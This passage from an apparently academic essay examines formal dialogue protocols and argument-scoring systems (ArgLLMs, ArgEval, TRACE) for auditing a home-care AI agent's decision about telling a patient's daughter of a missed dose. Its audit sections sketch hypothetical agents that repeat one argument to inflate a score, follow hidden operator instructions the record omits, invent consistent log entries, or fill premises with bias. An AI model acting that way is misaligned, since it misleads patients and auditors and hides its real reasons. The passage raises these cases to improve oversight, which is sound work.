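In one example, a car dealer tries to persuade a buyer which criteria to use in choosing a second-hand car. The dealer wants engine condition to come second and the number of owners third. The buyer prefers mileage and age, partly because a buyer can't judge an engine without taking it apart. In the middle of the argument, they agree to negotiate. The buyer accepts the number of owners in place of age, and the dealer accepts mileage in place of engine condition. The persuasion dialogue then resumes and closes at once, although neither has persuaded the other.

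McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that Walton and Krabbe would not consider this embedding valid, but think the participants should decide which combinations they want. This is reasonable for two traders who know what they are doing. However, the framework assumes that all participants are reasonable and consenting, and a tired patient may agree to every change of dialogue the agent proposes. Her consent shows that the shift was open, but the shift may still be inappropriate.

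Wells and Reed restrict the timing instead. In their system, the party who made a request may start bargaining only if it still stands by the request and the other party has just rejected it. In their ten-move example, one software agent asks another to perform a task and gives two reasons when challenged. The second agent rejects the request, so the first offers to do something in return. After a counteroffer and a better offer, the second agent accepts.

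The printed rules don't require a party to defend its claim before bargaining, although Walton describes this rule as doing so. The care agent could ask to call the daughter, be told "no", and immediately make an offer without giving any reason. Wells and Reed recognise the gap and suggest a stronger rule that would check the commitment store for at least one defence. A program could easily enforce that rule, but even a very bad defence would satisfy it.

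Their system carries the commitment stores over from persuasion to negotiation. When the second agent accepts the deal, the requested task enters its store, just as it would have if the arguments had succeeded. Only the offer, stored alongside the task, shows that the agents bargained. If a care agent's operator kept a summary that left out the offers, a deal would look like a change of mind.

### The missed dose, with the shifts marked

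Here is how the home-care dispute might run in McBurney and Parsons's framework. The patient dislikes reminders, which gives her something to trade.

| Step | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliberation opens | The agent proposes to discuss what to do about missed doses, and the patient agrees | The question, who proposed it, both consents, and what will happen if they reach no decision |
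| 2. Persuasion begins inside it | She says that the dispenser is faulty. They agree to settle whether the log is right | The point of interruption, the disputed claim, and who has to defend it |
| 3. Persuasion closes | The agent shows that a technician repaired the dispenser two days earlier. She concedes that she missed the dose | The concession, the evidence for it, and how the dialogue ended |
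| 4. Deliberation resumes | The agent recommends telling her daughter. She refuses, and neither has anything to add | Which commitments carried over, and that they still disagree about telling the daughter |
| 5. Negotiation opens | They agree to stop deliberating and look for a deal | Who proposed the change, both consents, and the reasons each had already given |
| 6. Negotiation closes | The agent offers to say nothing about this dose if she accepts evening reminders for a month. She offers two weeks, and the agent accepts | The exact terms, how long they last, and that neither party has changed its view |

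If D is the deliberation and P the persuasion dialogue, steps 1 to 4 have the form D[P|Φ]. The negotiation is not part of D, because the parties have closed D without a decision.

Step 4 needs a rule for conflicting commitments. The patient may have said during the deliberation that she took the tablet, then conceded in the persuasion dialogue that she didn't. McBurney and Parsons note in their later chapter that a designer can give priority to commitments from either the inner or the outer dialogue. Here the inner dialogue should prevail, since the parties opened it to settle whether she took the tablet. The agent should carry over only her concession that she missed one dose. She hasn't conceded that she often forgets or that her daughter ought to know.

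Step 5 gives both parties a reason to prepare for the bargaining. If the agent expects a negotiation, it may start by demanding more than it wants, such as a weekly report to the daughter, so it has something to give up. Recording the reasons for each demand makes this easier to spot, because the reasons for a demand invented for trading will often be weak.

### Several types in one sentence

People don't announce their shifts from one type of dialogue to another. The agent might say, "Your doctor's worried, so let me ring your daughter, and I'll stop nagging you in the mornings." That sentence contains an argument, a proposal and an offer. Walton concedes that in ordinary conversation a shift may go unnoticed, even by the people making it.

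Some critics think the trouble lies in the idea of a dialogue type. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that it combines an empirical notion (a kind of conversation people have) with a normative one (a model of how people ought to argue). Ihnen Jory (2016), in *Negotiation and Deliberation*, likewise finds it unclear whether Walton's types are descriptions or ideals. Walton answers that they are normative models, which real conversations need not match exactly. On this view, an auditor can use a type to judge a conversation that isn't a pure example of it.

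Mixed sentences can also be separated into their parts. Van Laar and Krabbe show that a series of offers and counteroffers contains implicit persuasion dialogues that an analyst can reconstruct. Castro goes further and treats negotiation over a policy as a kind of persuasion about what is good enough when the other side won't accept one's first choice. If two parties want 14 and 18 per cent renewable energy and settle on 16, each has persuaded the other that 16 is acceptable in the circumstances. This makes the boundary between negotiation and persuasion less sharp, but a label is still necessary because "16 is the best target" and "16 is the best target you'll agree to" are different claims.

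Walton's method is to work out which dialogue the parties were originally having and judge the later argument by that dialogue's rules. Doing this after the event is often guesswork. In one of his main examples, an argument about the Mexican War of 1848, he admits there is very little evidence of what the original dialogue was. Recording the type of dialogue at the start would have removed the need to guess.

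A designer can require the agent to send its reason, its proposal and its offer as separate moves, since it would be unreasonable to make the patient label her own sentences. When her reply is ambiguous, the agent can ask, "Do you agree that this would be best, or are you accepting it as a compromise?" Asking would slow the conversation, so it makes sense only when the answer will affect what the agent does or stores.

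### When the parties don't agree

McBurney and Parsons distinguish regular termination, where a dialogue achieves its objective, from irregular termination, where someone leaves early. Wells and Reed let either party withdraw after a challenge, an offer or a rejection. These rules end the conversation without settling the dispute. The agent must still either call the daughter or not, so the protocol needs another rule to decide which.

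| Ending rule | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | The agent does whatever the protocol specifies for cases of disagreement | Whoever prefers the default, and can get it by refusing every proposal |
| Human decision | A named person decides | The patient if she is that person, and probably the operator if its staff decide |
| Outside arbiter | Someone independent hears both sides and decides | Whoever can present the better case, and possibly whoever appoints the arbiter |
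| Postponement | The parties try again later | Whoever is content with the present arrangement |

A default is quick and predictable, but the side it favours has no reason to compromise, as in the bargaining over missed doses. There is a good case for making silence the default when the danger is small, because the agent can still call the next day but cannot undo a call it has made. The case weakens as the medical risk increases.

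A rule that "a human decides" is incomplete unless it specifies which human, because the patient, her daughter, her nurse and the operator's manager might all decide differently. Asking the daughter would also defeat the purpose, since she would have to learn about the missed dose to decide whether she should be told.

Using an outside arbiter creates a milder form of the same problem, because the patient has to reveal her private affairs to a stranger to protect them from her daughter. If she has conceded nothing and the arbiter rules against her, the record should show that she lost but should not add the winning claim to her commitments.

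Postponing the decision still leaves a default in place, because the agent is either telling the daughter or not telling her while the parties wait. Waiting is worthwhile if something will change, for example if the doctor can say on Monday how dangerous a missed dose is, or if the patient is too tired to continue. But the protocol should set a date to resume, or the party who prefers the current arrangement can postpone forever.

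Castro also mentions tossing a coin, which favours neither side, but the result doesn't depend on anything they have said. Whichever rule a designer chooses, the parties should know it before they start, because it affects how much each of them needs an agreement.

### What two AI companies say about disagreement

Companies that build language models have published rules for disagreements between a model and the people it works for. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to disagree with its users, the businesses that deploy it and Anthropic itself. Claude may raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would. It should not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained.

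The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, put more weight on a chain of command among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's goals, but then leave the choice to the user unless a higher-ranking rule forbids the request. It should not steer users towards an agenda of its own.

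Neither document is a formal dialogue protocol, because neither defines legal replies, commitment stores or the conditions for ending a dialogue. In the terms of the table above, both rely mostly on human decision, with some room for the model to refuse.

That works best when a person wants something done and the model objects. In the home-care dispute, the agent wants to act and the patient wants it not to, so a right to decline doesn't help the agent. Both documents also generally give the operator, the business that deploys the model, more authority than the user, within limits meant to protect users. If the operator has told the agent to inform families and the patient says no, the agent has opposite instructions from two humans, and a designer still has to decide which of them can settle the matter.

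## What can an auditor check in the record?

Suppose the agent did ring the daughter, and the patient complains to an auditor who has only the record. With a good protocol, the auditor can check whether every move was legal and whether the decision to ring follows from the recorded arguments and value ranking, sometimes by running a short program. The protocol alone can't establish whether the record shows what actually led the agent to ring, because an agent can obey every rule while something outside the record drives its decision.

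### Replaying the moves

The auditor checks legality by replaying the dialogue from the start. At each move, the auditor confirms that it was that party's turn and that the reply was legal, then updates the commitment stores. Suppose the agent's final entry is that the patient agreed her daughter should know, but the replay shows that the patient conceded only the missed dose. Then either the agent made a mistake or someone altered the record. The auditor can find this discrepancy without medical knowledge or an opinion about privacy.

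An auditor who replays a dialogue can't check rules about private beliefs. In the late 1990s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) proposed a standard language for software agents that defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, following Arcol, an earlier language from France Télécom. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of something only if the sender believes it and thinks the other doesn't. A care agent that says "You missed a dose" while believing that the log is wrong breaks this rule, but the transcript doesn't show the violation. The rule also forbids harmless remarks, such as repeating the agreed terms at the end of a negotiation, because the patient already knows them.

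In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that even full knowledge of an agent's internal construction may not be enough to determine what it believes. Singh instead defines messages by the public commitments they create, much as raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended. The sender becomes answerable for the message being true, for being sincere, and for being entitled to send it.

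| Message | What the sender answers for | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Inform: "The log shows a missed dose" | It is true, and the agent has reason to know it | The log |
| Promise: "I won't ring your daughter" | The agent will keep the promise, and is able to | The phone records and the agent's instructions |
| Permit: "You may tell my nurse" | The patient has the authority to allow it | The rules on consent |
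| Forbid: "Don't tell my daughter" | Her saying so binds the agent | The rules on whose instructions come first |

Sincerity is missing from the last column because an auditor can rarely check it. An insincere agent still breaks a commitment, but an auditor can usually detect this only if the agent's statements contradict each other.

The outcome of the complaint may depend on the last row. If the operator's instructions outrank the patient's, her "don't" was only a request, and the agent may not have broken any rule by ringing. Her complaint is then against whoever set that order of authority.

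### Protocols that a program can read

Automating the replay requires a machine-readable protocol. *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue* (Wells and Reed, 2012) provides a grammar for writing one, based on the features of games from Hamblin's onwards. Some of those features complicate an audit. In one of Walton's games, each player has a second, hidden commitment store that an outsider can't inspect. In another, a player who refuses to accept what follows from their own commitments may lose points but has not made an illegal move, so an auditor who looked only for illegal moves would miss the refusal.

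The grammar can show that a description is well formed, but a well-formed protocol may still allow a dialogue that never ends. *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines* (Hunter, 2014) offers a way to detect this before anyone uses the protocol. A program turns the rules and a starting position into a finite-state machine, a map of every situation the dialogue can reach and every move between them. The program can then search the map to see whether the dialogue can end and whether it must. In Hunter's smallest example, two agents believe opposite claims and each keeps replacing the other's claim with its own, so the map contains a loop with no exit. A designer could find the endless exchange between health and privacy in the same way.

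Hunter tested the method on random disputes with 20 arguments divided between two agents. All 100 trials finished within the 100-second limit when each agent had about 10 possible attacks, but 30 of the 100 ran out of time when each had about 18. A faster computer and a better algorithm would reduce the running time. However, Hunter's maps also include each agent's private beliefs and arguments, which a designer can invent for a test but an auditor, who has to work from the public rules, cannot.

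Singh adds that protocols of this kind usually specify the order of messages but not their content. If the patient asks why her daughter should know, and the agent replies with a message labelled as an argument that says only that it is raining, the messages are still in the correct order. Replaying the record doesn't check the labels either, so if a program has labelled the patient's "fine, whatever" as a concession, the auditor's program will accept it as one.

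### Recomputing the outcome

A dialogue can follow the protocol's rules and still have the wrong result in the record. With a value-based framework, the auditor can recompute which arguments survive under the recorded ranking. If *Tell* and *Don't tell* are the only arguments and the patient's recorded ranking puts privacy first, the decision to ring doesn't follow. The auditor can then ask the operator who put health first and on what authority. This check requires the record to show whose ranking applied and when they gave it, because otherwise the agent could add a convenient ranking afterwards.

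In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write the set of arguments and attacks that an ordinary conversation doesn't provide. They call these systems ArgLLMs. Given a claim, the model writes one argument for it and one against, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It also gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

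Let v₀ be the claim's base score, s the combined strength of its supporters and a the combined strength of its attackers. A single supporter simply contributes its own strength. Several supporters with strengths v₁ to vₙ combine to 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), and attackers combine in the same way. The claim's final strength is then:

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger
- v₀ − v₀(a − s) if the attackers are stronger
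- v₀ if they are equally strong

Suppose the claim that the agent should tell the daughter has a base score of 0.5. The argument that a missed dose endangers the patient supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the privacy argument attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent should tell her. If the patient contests the health argument and its strength falls to 0.4, the claim's final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent should not tell her.

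She could also add an argument instead of changing the score. If "the dispenser was faulty" attacks the health argument with a strength of 0.5, the health argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the final result is again 0.4.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the result in the wrong direction. For example, strengthening an argument against the claim can't make the claim stronger. But a change may have no effect. If the model gives one supporting argument a score of 1, the combined support is 1 however the patient changes the other supporting arguments.

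*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a prototype in which users change scores with a slider or add their own arguments. For a factual question, these are sensible ways to correct a mistake. In a dispute about values, a slider is closer to a veto, because anyone who can set the health argument's score to zero can win without giving a reason. The record should therefore show who changed a score, what it was before and why they changed it.

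Correct arithmetic can also hide a bad argument. Suppose that, after the patient's contest, the agent restates its health argument in three ways, each with a score of 0.4. Together they have a strength of 0.784, and the result rises to about 0.59, so the agent rings the daughter. The formula doesn't detect repetition, so the auditor has to read the arguments.

An ArgLLM also has no value ranking. Freedman and colleagues prompt the model for one score that covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A score of 0.8 for the health argument might reflect a very high probability that she missed the dose, or a heavy weight on health. A value-based framework represents these two things separately.

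### Corrections that carry over

A correction to an ArgLLM affects one decision, so the patient might have to make it again after the next missed dose. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with a system called ArgEval. A language model first reads policy documents and writes reusable arguments for and against each option, with conditions for when each argument applies. For a new case, the model extracts the facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. For example, a care agent's argument about the danger of missed doses might apply only to heart medicines.

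The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. The 360 invented patients covered every combination of five features, such as age and tumour location. Each method scored nine treatments for each patient, and they compared the scores with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. With the model Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2 per cent of the labels, compared with 86.3 per cent when the model scored the treatments directly. The worst version matched only 62.8 per cent. The test was lenient, since a score of 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

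The researchers then took a mediocre version, based on another model, and examined its output for one patient, which ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted some of the scores slightly and clarified two of the descriptions that the model used to extract facts. Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent.

That is a large gain from one case, but the researchers knew which treatments were right. A patient and an agent who disagree about privacy have no known right answer. If the patient's correction changed the shared arguments, the agent might also treat other patients differently without asking them. Corrections about facts are good candidates for sharing, but corrections about values should probably apply only to the person who made them. For both kinds of correction, the auditor needs to know which version of the arguments was in force when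 the agent decided.

### Accuracy and the starting score

An auditable method is of limited use if it often reaches the wrong answer. In Freedman and colleagues' tests on factual claims, ArgLLMs were about as accurate as the same models reasoning step by step. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) gives less favourable results. Its comparison used 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates and discussions, including whether a reply changed somebody's mind and whether a petitioner won in the Supreme Court.

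| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4% |
| "Decision model", which scores fixed answers, used directly | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' Qnt-Arg, with a neutral starting score | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, starting from the decision model's score | 78.4% |

Qnt-Arg generates arguments from the perspectives of the actual speakers, and scores each argument separately from its link to the claim. It did best overall, but only when its starting score was the decision model's own rating of the answer. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, it was about as accurate as asking the language model directly. These questions are mostly about who prevailed, so the results provide little evidence about which method would make better decisions about values.

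The starting score affects how hard it is to contest a decision. In the home-care example, if the model gives "tell the daughter" a base score of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first result is 0.92. After the patient gets the health argument reduced to 0.4, the result is still 0.72, so the agent rings the daughter. The patient would have to get that argument below about 0.16 to change the decision. An auditor should look at the starting score before reading any of the arguments. Using the model's opinion as the starting score also doesn't always improve accuracy. In ArgEval, it lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons.

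An auditor can still recompute the scores to find which arguments tipped a close decision, and therefore which to read most carefully. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Qnt-Arg correctly gives the "for" side a score of 0.526. Removing the effect of two rebuttals lowers the score to 0.492, which reverses the answer.

### A record that comes before the action

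An agent could also ring the daughter first and write its arguments later. To prevent this, Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE* that the system may make no lasting change until it has written a record with a verdict. Their standard format includes the claim, the evidence, the objections, any missing information and the version of the rules in force. The component that acts on the record must add what it did. Nobody may overwrite an entry, so corrections appear as new versions alongside the old ones.

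Chang and Chang's main illustration is a flood rescue. A prediction program gives a boat route a 0.92 chance of success, but other scores show that the program has little basis for a prediction in these conditions. The system holds the boat back and sends a drone, which finds debris blocking the channel. The boat then takes another route. The original forecast stays in the record, along with the reason for not acting on it. The numbers are invented, and they report no experiments.

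In TRACE, a favourable verdict on a claim does not give the agent permission to act. In the home-care case, the agent might have excellent evidence that telling the daughter would protect the patient's health, but it would still need the patient's consent. An auditor would look for both the evidence and the consent.

Chang and Chang acknowledge that their automatic checks test whether a record is consistent, not whether it is true. An agent that invents a log entry and fills in every field correctly will pass.

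### What made the agent ring?

Freedman and colleagues call an ArgLLM's explanations faithful because the formula computes the decision from the recorded arguments and scores. This is an advantage over asking a model to explain a decision it has already made, since its explanation may not match what produced the decision. But the guarantee covers only the final calculation. In both ArgLLMs and ArgEval, the scores still come from the model, and the record doesn't show why the model assigned them.

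Suppose the model would normally give the health argument 0.6 and the privacy argument 0.8, for a result of 0.4. The operator then adds a hidden instruction to encourage family contact, and the model swaps the two scores. The result is now 0.6, and the agent calls the daughter. Every move is legal and the arithmetic is right, but the record does not contain the instruction that changed the result. It would also not contain any argument that the model never wrote.

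In some systems, a language model decides the answer instead of the formula. In Qlt-Arg, Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, a program works out which pieces of evidence survive attack. A language model then receives all the evidence, with the survivors marked, and gives the answer. An auditor can recompute the marks but not the answer. In tests with ten pieces of evidence per question, every piece survived in 73 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, so the marks usually didn't distinguish one piece from another.

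To learn what drives an agent's decisions, an auditor has to experiment on the agent. The obvious test is to remove the operator's instruction, run the case again and see whether the scores change. Chang and Chang suggest checking that a verdict changes when the decisive evidence is removed and stays the same when only the wording changes. An auditor can also compare matched cases. The 360 glioblastoma patients form 180 pairs that differ only in the patient's sex, which should not affect the treatment. A consistent difference in the agent's decisions within pairs would show that sex influences them, even if it doesn't appear in the arguments.

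These tests need the same model, instructions and settings as the original decision, so the operator has to keep those as well as the transcript. Each test also has to be run several times, because a model may give the same argument a different score each time. The results show what tends to influence the agent, but they don't establish why it rang that morning.

### Privacy and cost

The patient wanted fewer people to know about her medicines, but a full record describes them in detail, along with her values and reasons. It may also mention the hospital procedure she had told nobody about. An auditor who reads the record learns all this too. The patient could keep a copy, which would help her show that the operator had removed something, but her daughter might find it.

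TRACE's rule against overwriting stops an operator from quietly changing the record, but it also stops the patient from having a painful entry removed. One compromise would be to store her words separately from the list of moves, so that the operator could delete the words on request and leave a note of the deletion. After a deletion, an auditor could still check the order of the moves, but not whether "concede" was a fair label for what she said.

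The amount of computing depends on how much the system reuses. In the glioblastoma test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scoring a treatment directly took about 5,200 input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An adapted ArgLLM used about 25,000 or more. ArgEval used about 350 to 1,400, including the tokens for writing its reusable arguments but not those for compiling the list of treatments.

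Chang and Chang reduce the cost by examining most messages only briefly. Their estimate of the average cost per passage is

c₀ + pₐ(c₁ + c₂) + pₐpₑc₃

where c₀ is the cost of checking whether the passage contains an argument, c₁ of recording the argument, c₂ of testing it and c₃ of a full debate about it. The fraction of passages that contain an argument is pₐ, and pₑ is the fraction of those that go to a debate. Suppose that these costs are 1, 20, 30 and 1,000 units, that a fifth of passages contain an argument, and that a twentieth of those need a debate. The average is then 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 units, compared with 1,051 for giving every passage the full treatment. The saving depends on recognising the important passages. A short remark such as "she doesn't need to know" could easily slip past a cheap first check.

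### Do auditors find more errors?

No published study appears to have tested whether auditors find more errors with a formal dialogue record than with an ordinary transcript. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLMs with people, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work.

The nearest evidence comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which compares a plain written chain of a model's reasoning with three interactive formats. People judged whether the reasoning was correct more accurately with the interactive formats, and most accurately with a graph, which also helped them find the exact step that was wrong. This is some reason to expect that a graph of arguments would help an auditor too. But the participants were looking for a mistake in reasoning they were shown, whereas an auditor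 may need to notice an argument that nobody made.

Researchers could test whether a formal record helps auditors by planting the same errors in plain transcripts and formal records of the same disputes. The errors could include a concession the patient never made, a miscalculated result, and a decision that came from a hidden instruction. Half the auditors would get the transcripts and half the formal records, and the researchers would compare the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken. The hidden instruction would be the most informative case, because a tidy record with correct arithmetic might make auditors less likely to suspect one.

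## Can language models make and recognise the moves?

An auditor can replay a dialogue only after a person or a program has turned the conversation into typed moves. People talk in ordinary sentences, so this requires deciding which move each sentence represents, filling in the premises the speaker left out, and working out which arguments attack which. Simon and Chris, the two programs that argued about capital punishment, skipped this step because they generated their moves directly. A language model would probably do the conversion for a care agent, which can't avoid it.

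### One sentence, three labels

Suppose the agent has argued that it should tell the patient's daughter because a missed dose endangers the patient's health. The patient replies, "And what's she supposed to do about it?" Under Prakken's rules, with an added move for plain questions, the result depends on which type of move her reply is labelled as.

| Label | What goes into the record | Agent's claim | What happens next |
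|---|---|---|---|
| Question | She asked what her daughter could do | In | The agent may answer, but is already winning |
| Why | She challenged the assumption that her daughter could help | Out | The agent has to support the assumption |
| Argue | She asserted that her daughter can do nothing, so there is no point in telling her | Out | The agent can ask her to back this up |

If the patient then goes to bed and the protocol follows whichever side is currently winning, the agent rings the daughter if the label is "question" and doesn't ring her if it is "why" or "argue". The choice between "why" and "argue" determines whether, the next morning, the agent must show that the daughter could help or the patient must show that the daughter couldn't.

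*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes PERSUASIO, a system in which a language model gives each sentence one of six labels after reading the two turns before it. A "why" asks for justification, while a "question" asks only for information or an opinion. The distinction is sensible, but the patient's sentence fits both definitions, and the two previous turns don't show whether she was curious or annoyed.

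Some sentences also need more than one label. A speaker who says "All right, I missed it, but that's no reason to ring her" concedes that she missed the dose but denies that this is a reason to phone. If the program allows only one label and records "concede", it loses the objection.

### The reasons people leave out

In this example, the agent never said that the daughter could help. Prakken's rules let the patient ask "why" only about a premise, so somebody has to add that claim to the agent's argument as a premise before her challenge is legal. An argument with a missing part is called an enthymeme.

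*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines the repair formally. The explicit argument is a pair (P, c), where P is the set of stated premises and c is the conclusion. An annotator adds a set Δ, which contains the missing premises and "if–then" statements from Walton's argument schemes that express the type of inference. The repair is complete when P and Δ together logically entail c. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) applies the method to a tweet about a vaccine. The stated premise is "I want to have babies", and the missing premise is that the vaccine causes infertility.

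If the premises entail the conclusion, the argument has no gaps, but the annotator may still have added a premise the speaker didn't mean. When the patient says "It's private", it follows that the agent shouldn't tell her daughter whether the annotator adds that she wants to keep the matter from everyone or only from her family. The method also makes her sound stricter than she probably is, because the annotators translate Walton's schemes, which allow for exceptions, into implications that have none. A program that copied the stricter premise into her commitment store would commit her to forbidding the agent to speak to an ambulance crew.

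The annotation guidelines require a missing part only if it is controversial. This keeps out trivia, but the parties may disagree about what is controversial. The agent's operator might think it obvious that a daughter would help, even though the patient disputes this.

Language models can fill such gaps on request. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), researchers gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and asked for one, two or three intermediate premises to connect them. They used the same method to get unhelpful premises, which leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. Because the model's additions depend on the request, an agent whose operator favoured family contact could add helpful premises to its own arguments and unhelpful ones to the patient's, and every quotation in the record would still be accurate.

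### Finding the attacks

Once the arguments are complete, a program has to connect them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do this in stages, first picking out premises and conclusions, then selecting the relevant ones, and finally linking them by support, attack or undercut. An undercut challenges the step from a premise to a conclusion without disputing either statement.

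Their graphs contain no cycles, which suits a textbook argument that works towards one conclusion but not the central dispute in the home-care case, where *Tell* and *Don't tell* attack each other and so form a cycle. A program restricted to acyclic graphs would have to drop one of the two attacks, and the argument that kept its attack would win.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) measured how well four models recover the links between arguments. It used 19 online debates from Debatepedia, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 11 to 39 arguments each. In both collections, the attacks and supports were already marked and formed no cycles. The researchers removed the marks and gave the models only the arguments, in their original order.

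The models had to rank the arguments by strength, and in some versions also list the links. The researchers compared the rankings with those from QuAD, a close relative of the DF-QuAD formula in ArgLLMs, with every argument starting at 0.5. These are the averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B:

| Instructions | Ranking, Debatepedia | Ranking, play | Links, Debatepedia | Links, play |
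|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, with three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A ranking score of 1 means the same order as QuAD, and 0 means no relation to it. The link score (F1) also has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses links or invents them.

For a protocol, the links matter more than the ranking, because a program can calculate the ranking from the links. A score of 0.71 is respectable but too low for an audit. If a program got each link right seven times in ten, independently of the others, it would get all five links in a small dispute right only about one time in six. Some mistakes would be harmless, but missing the attack from *Log wrong* on *Tell* would change what a health-first audience decides.

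The models also relied on the order of the arguments. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the links between them, Llama 3 70B's best ranking score on Debatepedia fell from 0.45 to 0.34. With the same instructions, its score on the play fell from 0.35 to 0.17. This reliance could cause errors in real conversations, which often jump between topics. The patient raised her privacy after several turns about the dispenser, and a model that relied on order might wrongly link her objection to the technician's repair.

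### People and models judging the same debates

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tested whether models can argue under dialogue rules and whether they can recognise what happened in the resulting debates. The rules were those of DE, the game that Yuan, Moore and Grierson proposed after finding faults in Mackenzie's. The figures below are from the July 2025 preprint, which covers 51 debates:

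- 10 between a person and ChatGPT, without the rules
- 28 between a person and GPT-4 Turbo, with the rules in its instructions
- 13 between two models, both with the rules

The original rules gave too little guidance about conceding, and the model sometimes challenged a person's statements one by one. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited the number of questions and added rules for concessions. The model could keep asking "why" because the rules nearly always allow it and the question commits the speaker to nothing. Human players usually stop because it gets tiresome, so the rules had not needed a limit.

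Participants rated the model with the rules as more persuasive than ChatGPT, at 3.8 against 3.1 out of 5. The preprint gives conflicting figures for how often annotators judged the person the winner. In one place it reports 30 per cent of the ChatGPT debates and 44 per cent of the debates with the rules, and in another it reports 50 and 29 per cent. The groups were too small for either pair of figures to prove much.

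Five professional annotators scored the arguments in the transcripts and chose the winners, without knowing that some of the players were models. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 then did the same task. The preprint reports agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o had the best score on every criterion, sometimes with an automatically tuned prompt.

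| What the judge had to decide | GPT-4o's best agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are they relevant? | 0.61 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Who won? | 0.49 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
| Do the reasons strengthen the claim? | 0.37 |
| Has the speaker answered the counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| Did the speaker give any reasons? | 0.30 |

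De Wynter and Yuan summarise the models' results as "near-chance agreement". That is fair for Phi-3.5, which had a kappa of 0 on three criteria, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. It is too harsh for GPT-4o's judgements of consistency and relevance. De Wynter and Yuan attribute the better scores to models overusing the most common label, but kappa largely corrects for this. A judge who gave every argument the same label would score 0, so GPT-4o must have detected some relevant differences between the arguments.

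The lowest score in the table, on whether a speaker has given any reasons, is the most worrying for a protocol, because a program has to tell an argument from a bare claim before it can do anything else. The annotators usually found reasons where the models often found none, and the models sometimes decided that a passage contained no argument at all. An error like that would remove the patient's argument before anyone weighed it. The version published in the Findings of the ACL, de Wynter and Yuan (2026), still lists the existence of supporting premises among the things models fail to grasp.

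Models also rarely called a draw. The annotators called about 12 of the debates draws (24 per cent), while GPT-4o called only one (2 per cent). If health and privacy rank equally, neither the patient nor the agent has justified its claim, but a judge that almost never calls a draw would still decide in favour of one of them.

On average, the models chose Player 2 as the winner in 62 per cent of debates, while the annotators did so in 37 per cent. Player 2 was the AI in the debates with people, so the models may have favoured text written by AI, or they may have favoured the second speaker. The gap appeared even though de Wynter and Yuan had used different models as judges and debaters to avoid bias, so a care agent's operator couldn't rule out a similar slant just by having a separate model label the moves.

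The annotators themselves often disagreed about who had won. Their agreement was 0.86 on the questions about arguments but only 0.41 on the winner, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.49. The 0.41 and 0.49 aren't strictly comparable, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion, but they give no sign that GPT-4o was worse at picking winners than another person would have been. Sternlicht et al. (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, similarly found that larger models can approximate individual people's judgements of debate speeches in some respects, although their overall pattern of judgement is quite different.

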